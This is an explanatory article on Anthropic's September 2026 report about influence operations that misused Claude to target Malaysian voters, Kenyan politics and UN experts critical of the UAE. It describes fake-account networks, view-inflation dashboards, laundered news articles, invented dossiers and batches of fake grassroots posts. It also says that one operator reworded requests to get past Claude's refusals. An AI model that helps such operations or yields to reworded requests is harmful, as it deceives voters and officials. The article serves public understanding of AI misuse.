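# Anthropic's September 2026 report on influence operations that used Claude in Malaysia, Kenya and for the UAE

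## What did Anthropic report in September 2026?

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on people it had caught misusing them. Claude models write text and computer code on request, and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The report's cases include nine influence operations, which are covert efforts to sway public opinion or official decisions. Three of them concern Malaysia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

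A commercial platform that Anthropic links to a technology company in Istanbul profiled Malaysian voters by constituency and ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. In Kenya, a single operator used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50. The posts praised a government minister or disparaged the opposition, and read as if ordinary citizens had written them. An operator whom Anthropic connects to UAE officials used Claude against the Muslim Brotherhood, an international Islamist movement, and against UN Special Rapporteurs, the independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on a country or theme.

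### The report and its nine cases

The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and follows three earlier reports from 2025. It describes seven areas of harm: hacking, surveillance, influence operations, fraud, the development of conventional weapons, biological misuse, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. The first press coverage led with topics other than influence operations. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), which gives the report's length as 154 pages, starts its account of the cases with spyware in Mali. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) opens with suspected Russian espionage and Chinese AI firms that Anthropic accuses of trying to copy Claude.

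The people in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models in only one case, which involved distillation, so none of the influence operators used them. The company warns that the cases are not typical. It chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, so readers can't infer from them how common such operations are or what share of them Anthropic catches. The report mostly paraphrases what the operators asked of Claude and quotes only a few phrases.

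Anthropic gives each actor a number beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", its internal label for someone who abuses AI. Besides the three operations above, the influence cases are a Russian operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic, a French advertising agency with about 70 fabricated news sites, several people producing copy for Russian state media, three Iranian state propaganda bodies, one person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news favouring the Awami League (the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising), and a network tied to the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an Iranian opposition movement in exile.

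### What counts as an influence operation

Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate public discussion with the intent to deceive or covertly influence people, usually while hiding the activity's origin, sponsorship or coordination. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, defines them as efforts to influence public or political debate and decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity. Neither definition requires the content to be false. Nimmo uses "disinformation" for the deliberate spreading of false information.

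In an invented example, a bus company wants the town council to cancel a rival's licence. It pays a marketing firm, which opens forty social media accounts in the names of residents who do not exist. For a week, the firm uses all forty to post complaints about the rival's late buses. The buses may well be late, but the company is still running an influence operation because the council believes it is hearing from passengers. If the company had complained under its own name, that would have been ordinary lobbying.

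Three narrower terms describe parts of this example. The forty accounts are an example of coordinated inauthentic behaviour because they work together while misleading others about who runs them. Passing off the paid complaints as spontaneous public anger is astroturfing. The marketing firm is selling influence-as-a-service, which is deceptive political campaigning by a private business for paying clients. According to Anthropic, hiring a firm gives the client deniability and makes the method available to people who could not build such a network themselves or would rather not.

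Of these terms, coordinated inauthentic behaviour has the most formal definition, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes accounts for it. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy limits the term to particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. That condition, which Meta has since dropped, would have mattered for someone like the Kenyan operator, who used the same method to advertise shops. Meta also has a subcategory, foreign interference, for networks whose operators are outside the country they target. That subcategory would cover a platform run from Istanbul for Malaysian audiences but not a Kenyan operator addressing Kenyans, though Meta's rules bind only users of its services.

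### Influence for hire before 2026

Firms were selling this kind of work before they had capable AI models. For *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and its partners, undercover reporters recorded a group called Team Jorge pitching disinformation, hacking and blackmail to prospective clients. The group claimed to have worked on dozens of presidential elections, for fees in the millions of dollars. The reporters verified that it could break into political targets' messaging accounts and run campaigns through fake accounts. They also found that it appeared to have meddled in Kenya's 2022 presidential election.

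Anthropic described an AI version of the trade in its first threat report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), published on 23 April. The report's most novel case was a commercial operator that ran more than 100 automated accounts on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a persona, an invented character with its own political leanings. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, depending on what the client wanted. Claude also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and judged the resulting images.

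The Hacker News (2025) drew further details from the full version of Anthropic's report. The operator stored the personas in JSON, a machine-readable text format, to track each character's history and themes across both platforms. The accounts were instructed to answer with humour or sarcasm if accused of being bots. Anthropic's researchers identified at least four campaigns. One promoted the UAE as a better place to do business and criticised European regulation, and another praised development projects and political figures in Kenya. Other material covered energy security for European audiences, cultural identity for Iranian ones, and Albanian politicians.

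The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. No post went viral, and the operator does not seem to have wanted that, since the accounts mostly took moderate positions and aimed to stay in conversation for a long time. Anthropic thought the narratives were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm that any state was behind them. It also does not connect this network with the people it caught working on Kenya and the UAE in 2026. The published evidence shows only that the same two countries come up again.

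The operators in the 2026 cases asked Claude for more than posts and reactions. Anthropic found them using it to write doctrine manuals, build databases of targets and compile dossiers on named people or groups. Several kept standing instructions in files that Claude reread in each new session, so an operation could run for hundreds of sessions without anyone explaining its purpose again.

### What a model provider can see

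A social network normally discovers an influence operation after the posts are already in circulation. An AI company may discover it sooner, because operators use its model to plan the campaign, choose targets and draft the material. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) calls this an intermediate phase, when the operator has an internet connection, email addresses and social media accounts but has not yet published the finished product. The report describes email and internet providers as "upstream" of the AI company and social networks as "downstream".

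Besides seeing an operation early, Anthropic can see direct evidence of intent that is hard to get from the posts alone. A moderator at X who finds fifty similar posts has to infer that one person is behind them, but Anthropic could read the Kenyan operator's explicit instruction to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots comment.

Anthropic cannot follow text once an operator has copied it out of Claude. It acknowledges that its visibility ends when an operation goes live, and that it then depends on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting. In its case on Russian state media, investigators matched individual pieces of Claude's output with published items, including a Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views and copy that went out on air, but they could not tell what share of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

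Even at the drafting stage, Anthropic may see only part of the work, since an operator may use several tools. The operator in Bangladesh had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts, but Claude could not generate the images. Anthropic supposes that the operator used the prompts with another company's model.

For this reason the companies share information. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of web domains belonging to an Iranian operation known as STORM-2035. OpenAI used that information to search its own records and found ChatGPT accounts that the same people were using to generate posts for X and Instagram. OpenAI passed this on, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, which nobody had publicly linked to STORM-2035 before.

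### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic grades how far each operation spread using the six categories that Nimmo proposed in 2020. He started from the premise that outsiders cannot directly measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, because they seldom know the operators' goals, they usually find the operation after it has started, and too many other things affect opinion on a large political subject. Raw traffic is a poor substitute. For example, news outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts. Nimmo points out that this figure left out every other platform and did not allow for fake accounts inflating the numbers.

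What researchers can observe is whether a message travels from one community to another. Nimmo calls the place where the operator first plants it the insertion point. A breakout moment comes when people outside the operation carry it to a new audience. The categories rise with the number and kind of such moments:

- Category One: the material stays on one platform, within the community where the operator planted it. In 2017 a campaign on Twitter accused Polish protesters of astroturfing. It was itself heavily astroturfed, produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, and was back to nothing within a couple of hours.
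- Category Two: the material either reaches new communities on a single platform, or appears on several platforms and breaks out on none. Spamouflage Dragon, a spam network favourable to the Chinese government, had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. All the reactions to its posts came from its own accounts.
- Category Three: the material is on several platforms and breaks out on several, but has not reached the mainstream media. The American conspiracy theories Pizzagate and QAnon were at this stage before the press took notice. Few operations stay here long, in Nimmo's view, because a story that spreads this well tends to attract reporters.
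- Category Four: mainstream media carry it. Iranian operators put a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations on a fake website, and Reuters briefly reported it.
- Category Five: a celebrity or a prominent politician repeats it. The musician Roger Waters falsely called the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, "fake", a claim that the Russian and Syrian governments were spreading.
- Category Six: it leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the US Democratic National Committee, and their release led the committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, to resign.

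A category describes an operation at one moment, so the same operators can move up and down the scale. Nimmo puts the Internet Research Agency at the top in late 2016, but finds it confined to one platform with limited breakout by October 2019. A high category also doesn't prove that an operation succeeded. In May 2016 the agency covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring firearms, which was enough for Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people attended one rally and about 60 attended the other, and nobody was hurt.

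The scale is also poorly suited to measuring operations that do not need a large audience. Anthropic noticed this with the 2025 network, whose accounts were cultivating relationships, and called for additional ways to evaluate such work. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* responds with a framework that also considers how deeply fake accounts have become embedded in a community, exchanges between individual people and AI systems, and the information contained in the models themselves. The UAE operation illustrates the problem because part of it consisted of testimony written for a session of the UN Human Rights Council, where persuading a few diplomats might matter more than being widely shared online.

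Anthropic places the three operations as follows.

| Operation | GTG number | Type of actor | Target | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | GTG-84005 | Commercial platform with links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Istanbul | Malaysian voters; an opposition politician and civil-society groups | Two |
| Kenya | GTG-54004 | Single domestic operator, name unknown, who also did retail marketing | Kenyan public before the 2027 general election | One |
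| UAE | GTG-84002 | Single operator with links to UAE government officials | Muslim Brotherhood; UN Special Rapporteurs; European lawmakers and journalists | Three |

Anthropic bases the Three on activity across several social media platforms, although Nimmo's definition also requires breakouts on them. Among the other six cases, Anthropic also gave the Iranian and Bangladeshi operations a Three, and gave the French agency and the MEK network a Two. It assigned no category to the Russian state-media work. It gave its highest rating, a Four, to the operation in the Central African Republic, whose material Radio Lengo Songo broadcast every day on 98.9 FM.

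## How did the platform aimed at Malaysian voters work?

The platform was a single campaign product that combined profiles of every parliamentary constituency, a network of fake accounts, a news website, and files of allegations about opponents. Its operators used Claude to build the software, rewrite articles and revise the files. Anthropic links the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company. The company denies any involvement, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026).

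### The electoral background

Malaysia elects the 222 members of its lower house from single-member constituencies, and the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. A party that loses a seat by 200 votes gets nothing for the votes it won there, so campaigns pay close attention to seats that could go either way. Knowing who lives in a constituency and how it voted last time helps them decide where to spend money and what to talk about.

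The current parliamentary term ends in December 2027. As Teoh explains in *UMNO and PAS push for early polls* (2026), parliament then dissolves automatically, and an election must follow within 60 days, which makes February 2028 the latest possible date. Two large parties want Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to go to the polls much sooner. They are UMNO, a Malay nationalist party inside the governing alliance, and PAS, the Islamist party that leads the opposition. Anwar's most recent estimate, from 25 November 2026, appears in Malaysiakini's *GE16 likely before or after National Day 2027, says PM* (2026). (GE16 is the sixteenth general election, and National Day is 31 August.)

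Anthropic found that the platform's targeting concentrated on race, religion and royalty, which Malaysians often call the "3R". Malays are the largest ethnic group, alongside other indigenous peoples and large Chinese and Indian minorities. The constitution makes Islam the religion of the federation, defines Malays as Muslims, and gives Malays and the indigenous peoples of Sabah and Sarawak a special position. Nine hereditary rulers take turns serving as king and head the Islamic faith in their own states. An argument about race, religion or royalty can therefore easily involve the other two.

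Such arguments have led to violence, including deadly riots between Malays and Chinese after the May 1969 general election. The Sedition Act makes it a crime to promote hostility between races or contempt for the rulers. In the November interview, Anwar complained that social media made it easy for people to pose as experts and offer religious interpretations for political ends, Malaysiakini reported.

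### Constituency profiles

The operators loaded census data, electoral data and millions of voter records into the platform, and used them to profile voters in all 222 constituencies. Claude built the targeting system.

Anthropic does not publish any of the profiles, but the data suggests what they could contain. A census describes the population of an area, past results show how it voted, and voter records list the people registered there. In an invented example, the data might show that a constituency is 60% Malay and 30% Chinese, and that the last winner had a majority of 800 votes. A campaign could then guess which of the sensitive subjects would cause the most anger there, and how many people it needed to win over or discourage from voting.

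The "millions" of records in the voter data could cover most of Malaysia's electorate or a fairly small part of it. The electoral roll had about 21 million names at the 2022 election.

It is also unclear how much of the data Claude itself read. Koh (2026), in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds*, says the operators fed census and electoral data into the model. Anthropic says only that the operators had "ingested" the data and used Claude to build a targeting system with it. Claude could have done this without seeing any voter records, by writing a program to sort them.

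These profiles were part of an influence operation because the rest of the product would have delivered the chosen message under false identities. Compiling similar profiles is not deceptive in itself, and political parties in many countries do it.

Anthropic's account does not explain how messages based on the constituency profiles would reach voters in those constituencies. The channels it lists are X accounts, a website and a YouTube channel, where an ordinary post can reach people anywhere in the country. To use a profile of a single constituency, a campaign would normally need something more local, such as advertisements restricted by area, neighbourhood messaging groups or door-to-door canvassing. The operators may have intended the profiles for a client's own campaign staff, or may have included them mainly to attract buyers. Anthropic gives no example of a post based on a constituency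 profile.

### Fake accounts and dashboards

The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Claude helped build and run this network, including the functions that made new accounts look genuine before the operators used them and that helped the accounts avoid detection. The operators also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards from which one person could manage the accounts and follow their results.

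Dashboard users could set how many artificial views each "target" should receive. In Anthropic's examples, the target was someone the network was promoting. One request was for a million views in support of the sitting Prime Minister. The dashboards then recorded the likes and views that the fake accounts generated for each target.

X shows a view count under each post, so inflating that count makes a politician look more popular without anyone writing propaganda. It also makes the count useless as a measure of audience, because a thousand accounts averaging a thousand views each could supply a million views without any real person seeing the posts.

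The Malaysian accounts served mainly to raise engagement figures, unlike the conversational personas in Anthropic's 2025 case. Anthropic shows that some of the Malaysian accounts also reposted and shared the platform's content.

### How an article reached Malaysia Pulse

Malaysia Pulse presented itself as a Malaysian news outlet. Its operators used Claude to rewrite other publishers' articles for it. Anthropic does not trace any single article from start to finish, but its description is detailed enough to follow a hypothetical one. Suppose a Malaysian newspaper publishes a report about the price of cooking oil.

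1. The platform's software copies the report from the newspaper's website.
2. Claude rewrites it in different words.
3. Claude rewrites the new version, and the process repeats several times. The facts about cooking oil may survive, but the text looks less and less like the newspaper's.
4. The operators add the name of a journalist who does not exist.
5. Malaysia Pulse publishes the result as its own reporting.

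A reader who sees both versions could reasonably think that two newsrooms had looked into the price of cooking oil, when only one had. Even if the story is entirely accurate, it misleads readers about who wrote it and whether Malaysia Pulse has any reporters.

The site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media. The sources Anthropic names are TV BRICS, the Russian state outlets Sputnik and RIA, the Chinese news agency Xinhua, and CGTN, China's international television network. Malaysia Pulse removed the attribution, so if it ran a favourable Xinhua article about a Chinese infrastructure project, the praise would seem to come from an independent Malaysian outlet.

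Malaysians can already find Chinese and Russian state material through open channels, including embassies and news aggregators. Someone reading an article on Xinhua's own site can take into account that the Chinese government owns it, but a reader of Malaysia Pulse had no reason to do so. The copying is not evidence that the Russian or Chinese government took part, because anyone can copy a published article without the publisher's agreement.

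Malaysia Pulse's political aim is less clear. The French advertising agency in Anthropic's report also had Claude rewrite genuine journalism for fake outlets, and Anthropic found that the agency slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic does not report that kind of slanting at Malaysia Pulse. It says that the operators used Claude to "rewrite and launder fake news", but it does not identify any specific false story on the site. The ordinary news may have been there to make occasional political items less suspicious, because a site that regularly reports on prices and traffic looks like a working newsroom.

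The operation also had a YouTube channel, which had published only one video.

### The invented dossiers

The operators produced files styled as intelligence reports, containing allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude helped revise these files through successive versions, although it refused some requests and recognised one document as material for political defamation.

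Anthropic states that the operators made the allegations up entirely, but the specific evidence it cites is weaker. Claude's own research found nothing to corroborate the claims about named individuals, which does not prove the claims false, particularly if they concern private conduct that would leave no public record. Anthropic may be more definite because it could also read the operators' instructions as they built the files, but it does not quote those instructions.

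People tend to read a dossier differently from an angry post because its headings, neutral tone and orderly list of findings make it look as if somebody has investigated. A dossier can also do damage without being published, for example if a journalist, an employer or an official receives it privately and starts asking questions. Anthropic does not say whether anyone outside the operation received these files, so it is not known whether the operators used them.

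### A defensive product or a political one?

The platform posed as a provider of defensive cyber intelligence and tools against disinformation, but the operator's documentation described it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic does not say which potential customers saw which description.

The defensive description was believable because products for fighting disinformation share features with products for running influence operations. A company that fights disinformation also monitors large numbers of social media accounts, collects news articles to see where a story started, and writes reports on the people spreading it. A buyer who saw only a feature list of account dashboards, news collection and intelligence reports might not have noticed anything wrong.

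The operators' use of those features shows that the platform was an influence operation rather than a monitoring service. They ran a thousand fake accounts, which a company that looks for other people's fake accounts doesn't need. Malaysia Pulse removed Xinhua's name from articles, whereas a monitoring company would trace unattributed articles back to Xinhua. The platform also had a setting for the number of artificial views a politician should receive, which has no defensive purpose.

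The defensive label would also have suited a government customer. The operator pursued a contract with the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the communications regulator, although Anthropic found no evidence that it won one. After Claude refused a request, the operator negotiated more neutral language and kept working towards the same function.

Anthropic has better evidence of what the platform was built to do than of how well it worked. Its investigators could see the operators using Claude to create the targeting system, the account software and the dashboards, and they identified accounts, a website and a YouTube channel outside Claude. But "military-grade" and "real-time" are the seller's words. Koh and Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) both repeat the slogan, but they take it from Anthropic's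 report, so they don't independently confirm that the product matched it.

The same caution applies to the dashboards. One recorded figures in the millions for a senior Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them because they came from the operator's own tools. A seller has a reason to show customers large totals. The totals could also be too high without any intent to deceive if the dashboard counted views the software had tried to generate, since X might have discarded some of them.

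## How did one operator in Kenya produce fake grassroots support?

The Kenyan operation was much simpler than the Malaysian platform. One person wrote the posts with Claude, and fake accounts and local influencers spread them on X. Anthropic describes a template that the operator used for both shops and politicians, but no voter database, dashboards or news site.

### The politicians in the posts

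Kenya holds its next general election in August 2027, when President William Ruto can seek a second and final term. His coalition, Kenya Kwanza, took power in 2022. In 2024, after mass protests over a tax bill, Ruto brought several politicians from what was then the main opposition party into his cabinet. One of them, Opiyo Wandayi, became energy minister (Kenya calls its ministers Cabinet Secretaries).

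Ruto's opponents have formed an alliance called the United Opposition. Its leaders say they will back a single presidential candidate, but several of them want to be that candidate. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that Martha Karua, a speaker at an opposition rally in October, promised to announce the choice later.

The operator's posts targeted two of the president's critics, Rigathi Gachagua and Uhuru Kenyatta. Gachagua was Ruto's deputy until parliament removed him in October 2024, and is now one of the alliance's leaders. Kenyatta was president from 2013 to 2022 and cannot stand again, but the Jubilee Party, which he helped to found, is promoting his former interior minister, Fred Matiang'i, for the opposition ticket. Techweez's *Claude Used to Push Pro-Government Propaganda in Kenya* (2026) describes both men as increasingly critical of the government.

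### Fifty posts at a time

The operator decided on the message before using Claude. In some sessions, they gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags to work from. They also frequently brought 50 topics or tweets they had already drafted and asked Claude to refine them and make them sound more human.

Claude then produced exactly 50 posts on the chosen theme. It counted the characters in each one, which matters on X because free accounts can't post more than 280, and formatted the batch for use on several platforms. The operator told Claude that the posts should look like grassroots comment, not a coordinated campaign.

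As an invented example of what that instruction asks for, suppose the talking point is that the minister listened to people who could not afford higher electricity bills. The first post might come from a barber who runs clippers all day, the second from a mother counting the units left on a prepaid meter, and the third might be a joke about finally leaving the lights on. All three make the same point, but to a reader scrolling past, they would seem to come from unconnected people.

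In several sessions, Claude also put the batch on a small interactive page with a "copy all" function, so the operator could paste all 50 posts at once into a scheduling tool or a group chat. Anthropic does not explain where the posts went, or whether the operator controlled the accounts that published them, but it found clusters of fake accounts commenting on material about Wandayi.

The total output may have been small. Anthropic mentions "several sessions" without giving a number, and six sessions with one batch each would come to only 300 posts.

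### Cheaper power and a divided opposition

A large share of the posts praised Wandayi for stopping a rise in electricity prices, under the hashtags #PowerReliefKE and #PoweringTheNewKenya. *No Electricity Price Increase as Kenya Power Drops Tariff Review Plan* (Kamau, 2026) reports that Kenya Power, the national electricity distributor, applied to the energy regulator on 31 March 2026 for a tariff review that could have raised prices from July 2026 through 2029. Wandayi did announce on 3 June that the company had withdrawn the application, so the posts about it probably date from June or later.

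The praise overstated Wandayi's role in stopping the electricity price rise. Anthropic calls the rise "scheduled", but Kenya Power had only applied for it. The Kenyan state owns just over half of the company, so the minister was halting a request from a business that his own government controlled. *Kenya Power shelves bid to hike electricity cost after uproar*, by Kamau and Nyarianya, reports that the government gave in to public pressure and told the company to withdraw its application. The operator then invented Kenyans who thanked the minister for the decision.

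The operator's other political message, that the United Opposition was breaking apart before the election, also had some basis in fact. Gachane found in *Opposition's unity pledge unravels as rival strategies emerge ahead of 2027* that its leaders were pursuing parallel alliances and that the path to a single candidate was increasingly uncertain. allAfrica reported that when Kalonzo Musyoka, another of the alliance's leaders, launched a presidential platform in June, he had to explain why Gachagua, Matiang'i and Karua were not there.

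Opposition leaders have repeatedly denied the split. In July, Musyoka, Matiang'i and two colleagues told a church congregation that such claims were "propaganda", according to *Kalonzo, Matiang'i shut down rift claims, vow to stay united* (Owiti, 2026). They were responding to general reports of divisions, two months before anyone outside the AI companies is known to have heard of this operation. By late September, Gachagua was predicting a split, according to an allAfrica headline. But in November, Matiang'i was still telling churchgoers that the opposition did not have two camps, allAfrica reported.

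The deception therefore lay more in how many people seemed to be making the claims than in the claims themselves. When one columnist predicts that the alliance will collapse, a voter can ask what that columnist knows and whom they favour. Voters can't easily do that with fifty similar remarks from apparent strangers, which also suggest that most of the country already agrees.

Anthropic thinks that promoting the government while disparaging its rivals is consistent with a single, coordinated electoral effort. But it has not identified a client, and the operator's other work shows that the same template could serve several clients.

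### The same template for shops

The operator used the names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer" to do the same work for Kenyan retail brands, which Anthropic does not name. The workflow was the same, and the template matched word for word. In one job, the operator had a promotional announcement rewritten as a series of tweets that looked like ordinary conversation, with a link in every fifth post.

In a batch of 50, that pattern puts a link in every fifth post, or ten posts in all. If a furniture shop were advertising a weekend mattress sale, the first four posts might be a complaint about a bad back, a question about where to find a decent mattress, a remark that a cousin had just bought one, and a question about whether the shop delivers. The fifth would link to the sale. The batch would go through that cycle ten times with different wording.

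The 40 posts without links make the other 10 look less like advertising. Shoppers would notice 50 posts with the same link, and X could filter them as spam fairly easily. Anthropic mentions links only in the retail posts. A political batch advertised no product, and its shared hashtags were enough to connect the posts.

### Kenya's trade in paid hashtags

The operator was working in an established business. Anthropic notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to manipulate public discussion. Clients often want a place in X's list of trending topics, which shows users the subjects that many accounts are suddenly posting about. A hashtag on the list reaches people who follow none of the accounts promoting it.

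Odanga Madung, a Kenyan researcher, described the trade in 2021 for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. In one study, Madung examined Twitter campaigns against Kenyan politicians and activists who supported bills on reproductive health. Thousands of the tweets repeated identical hashtags, phrases and images. Some accounts tweeted only the hashtags, and the posts were synchronised for particular times of day. People in the business linked the campaigns to CitizenGO, a conservative pressure group based in Spain.

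One influencer also told Mozilla Foundation researchers that owners of verified accounts, which then carried a blue tick as proof of identity, often rented them out for disinformation campaigns. Screenshots from one source supported this, but all the account owners the foundation contacted denied it.

An earlier pro-Ruto network also mixed politics with advertising. *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, examined X accounts that defended Ruto during the 2024 protests. Some of these accounts had advertised a supermarket chain, and others in the network promoted a flour brand and an outdoor equipment shop. At least 29 accounts appeared to be connected to Twiva, a marketing firm that recruits influencers to promote small businesses. Twiva did not answer DFRLab's questions,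 and not every account that pushed the political hashtags took part in the commercial work. The targets in 2024 already included Kenyatta and Gachagua, who was still deputy president.

Amnesty International's *This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how such a team works. Amnesty interviewed a young man it calls John, who runs covert campaigns on X for political and commercial clients. He belongs to a network of about 20 people who organise through WhatsApp, and he knew of five such networks. For government work, an official contact decides the key messages, and the team turns them into posts with catchy hashtags and pictures, often made with AI tools. They start by six in the morning, post every few minutes and amplify one another's posts. They aim to reach the top five trends in Kenya and can publish up to 3,000 posts in a morning.

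John is a single anonymous source, but his numbers are plausible. He said each member typically runs a dozen or more accounts, so 20 people would have about 240, and 3,000 posts would mean 12 or 13 per account. The Kenyan data journalist Linda Ngari, whose work Amnesty cites, counted about 200 accounts that published more than 3,000 tweets on the morning of 8 July 2024, or roughly 15 each. John said he took no part in that campaign, so Ngari's figures describe a separate job of similar size.

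The whole service cost 25,000 to 50,000 Kenyan shillings a day, which Amnesty converts to about $190 to $390. Split equally among 20 people, that is 1,250 to 2,500 shillings each. At 3,000 posts, the client paid about 8 to 17 shillings per post, or 6 to 13 US cents.

### What Claude added

Anthropic concludes that the model's main value to the operator was volume and the appearance of authenticity. The appearance of authenticity seems more important, because John's network could already produce 3,000 posts in a morning, equal to 60 of the Kenyan operator's batches. Those posts cost only a few cents each, so AI could not save much money. Claude did let one person write what had previously taken a team, since nobody can easily think of 50 different ways to praise a tariff decision.

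The older campaigns achieved their volume by repeating the same text, which made them easier to detect. DFRLab found seven accounts that had published an identical thread within three minutes. A researcher can find such copies by searching for one sentence. If each account had used a different post from one of Claude's batches, that search would have found only one of the seven.

Some clues would remain. The operator could vary everything in a post except the hashtag, because a hashtag can trend only if many accounts use exactly the same one. Accounts that post at the same times and mostly promote each other are also suspicious, however well written their posts are. Anthropic could still see the same message about the tariff repeated across different conversations.

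The operator, not Claude, decided to praise Wandayi and attack the opposition, and did so before asking for any posts. John's team similarly got its messages from his government contact. The operator still needed accounts with followers. John said an account needed at least 10,000 followers to qualify for this sort of work, and that building such a following could take a year.

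## How did the UAE operation work against UN experts and the Muslim Brotherhood?

The Malaysian and Kenyan operators wanted to influence voters. The operator in the UAE case also ran publicly visible fake accounts, but aimed much of the work at diplomats, lawmakers and journalists. This person used Claude to produce human rights reports, speeches for a UN meeting and files on individual critics. The campaign's two connected aims were to damage the Muslim Brotherhood and to counter criticism of the UAE's part in the war in Sudan.

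### The war in Sudan and the accusations against the UAE

In April 2023 war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force whose leader had shared power with the army's leader until then. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that UN experts and others have repeatedly accused the UAE of supporting the RSF, and that the UAE denies it.

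Some of the most detailed accusations concern Colombian fighters. *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea, 2026), an 83-page investigation for the campaign group Human Rights Watch, presents evidence that a security company in Abu Dhabi has hired hundreds of Colombian contractors since 2024, and that they went to Sudan to fight alongside the RSF. Contractors were in El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, in October 2025, when the RSF captured the city and committed widespread killings and rape. UN investigators said those events bore "the hallmarks of genocide". One contractor told Shea that Emirati nationals had trained him at a military base in the UAE. He then left secretly through the back of the airport and flew via Chad to Nyala, the RSF's de facto capital, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

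In early September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Sudan found that private entities, intermediaries and recruiters working from countries including the UAE and Colombia had helped supply the RSF with people, training and weapons, Al-Monitor reported. This finding stops short of accusing the UAE government, since a company in Abu Dhabi could hire fighters without government orders. The Human Rights Council discussed the mission's report at the opening of its 63rd session, which began on 7 September, three days before Anthropic published its findings. The United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) gives the session's programme. In December, Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) directly accused UAE authorities of training and instructing the Colombians.

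Sudan's army-led government has made the same charge at the Council. Its attorney general denounced UAE support for the RSF, according to a Sudanese state news agency report carried in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025). When a Sudanese representative raised the matter again at the 61st session, in early 2026, the Emirati diplomat Shahd Matar used the UAE's right of reply to call the speech a "failed attempt to lecture this chamber on the rule of law", according to Gulf News' *UAE denies false Sudan allegations at UN Human Rights Council*. Nukta's *UAE denounces false claims by Sudanese warring party* reports that the UAE also said its accuser had links to extremist groups. The UAE issued another long denial in November in response to a UN report on its role, according to PassBlue's *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War* (2026).

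The UAE also had a candidate for UN Secretary-General in 2026, the diplomat Lana Nusseibeh. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2026) accused her of a long record of denying the country's abuses in Sudan and Yemen. Anthropic's account doesn't connect the candidacy with the operation, but the candidacy gave the UAE another reason to care about its reputation at the UN.

### Why the UAE opposes the Muslim Brotherhood

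The Muslim Brotherhood began in Egypt in 1928. It wants Islam to guide government as well as private life, and its branches and offshoots range from legal political parties to Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. The UAE's hereditary rulers allow no political parties and regard the Brotherhood as a threat because it can organise large numbers of people and claims a religious authority of its own. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Brotherhood's candidate won Egypt's presidency. In 2013 a UAE court convicted 69 people of plotting against the state, many of them linked to a local Islamist group, and in 2014 the government listed the Brotherhood as a terrorist organisation.

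Sudan's Islamists, some of whom came from the Brotherhood, supported Omar al-Bashir, the general who ruled from 1989 to 2019. Islamist fighters have joined the army's side in the current war. A campaign against the Brotherhood in Sudan therefore also hurts the army, which is fighting the RSF and is the UAE's main accuser, so one operation could cover both subjects.

Critics say the UAE applies the label far too widely. *The UAE's Internationalist Authoritarianism*, published by DAWN, an advocacy group that campaigns against repression in the Middle East, argues that Abu Dhabi calls its critics "Islamists" to exploit Western fear of Islam.

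### Who speaks at the Human Rights Council

The Human Rights Council has 47 member states and meets in Geneva. It can pass resolutions, order investigations and appoint Special Rapporteurs, but it cannot punish a government. The rapporteurs' themes include torture and the right to health, two mandates that appear in the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council*. Rapporteurs are unpaid and are not UN staff. They visit countries, write to governments about alleged abuses and report publicly to the Council. They can't compel a government to do anything, so their influence depends on whether others trust their facts and impartiality.

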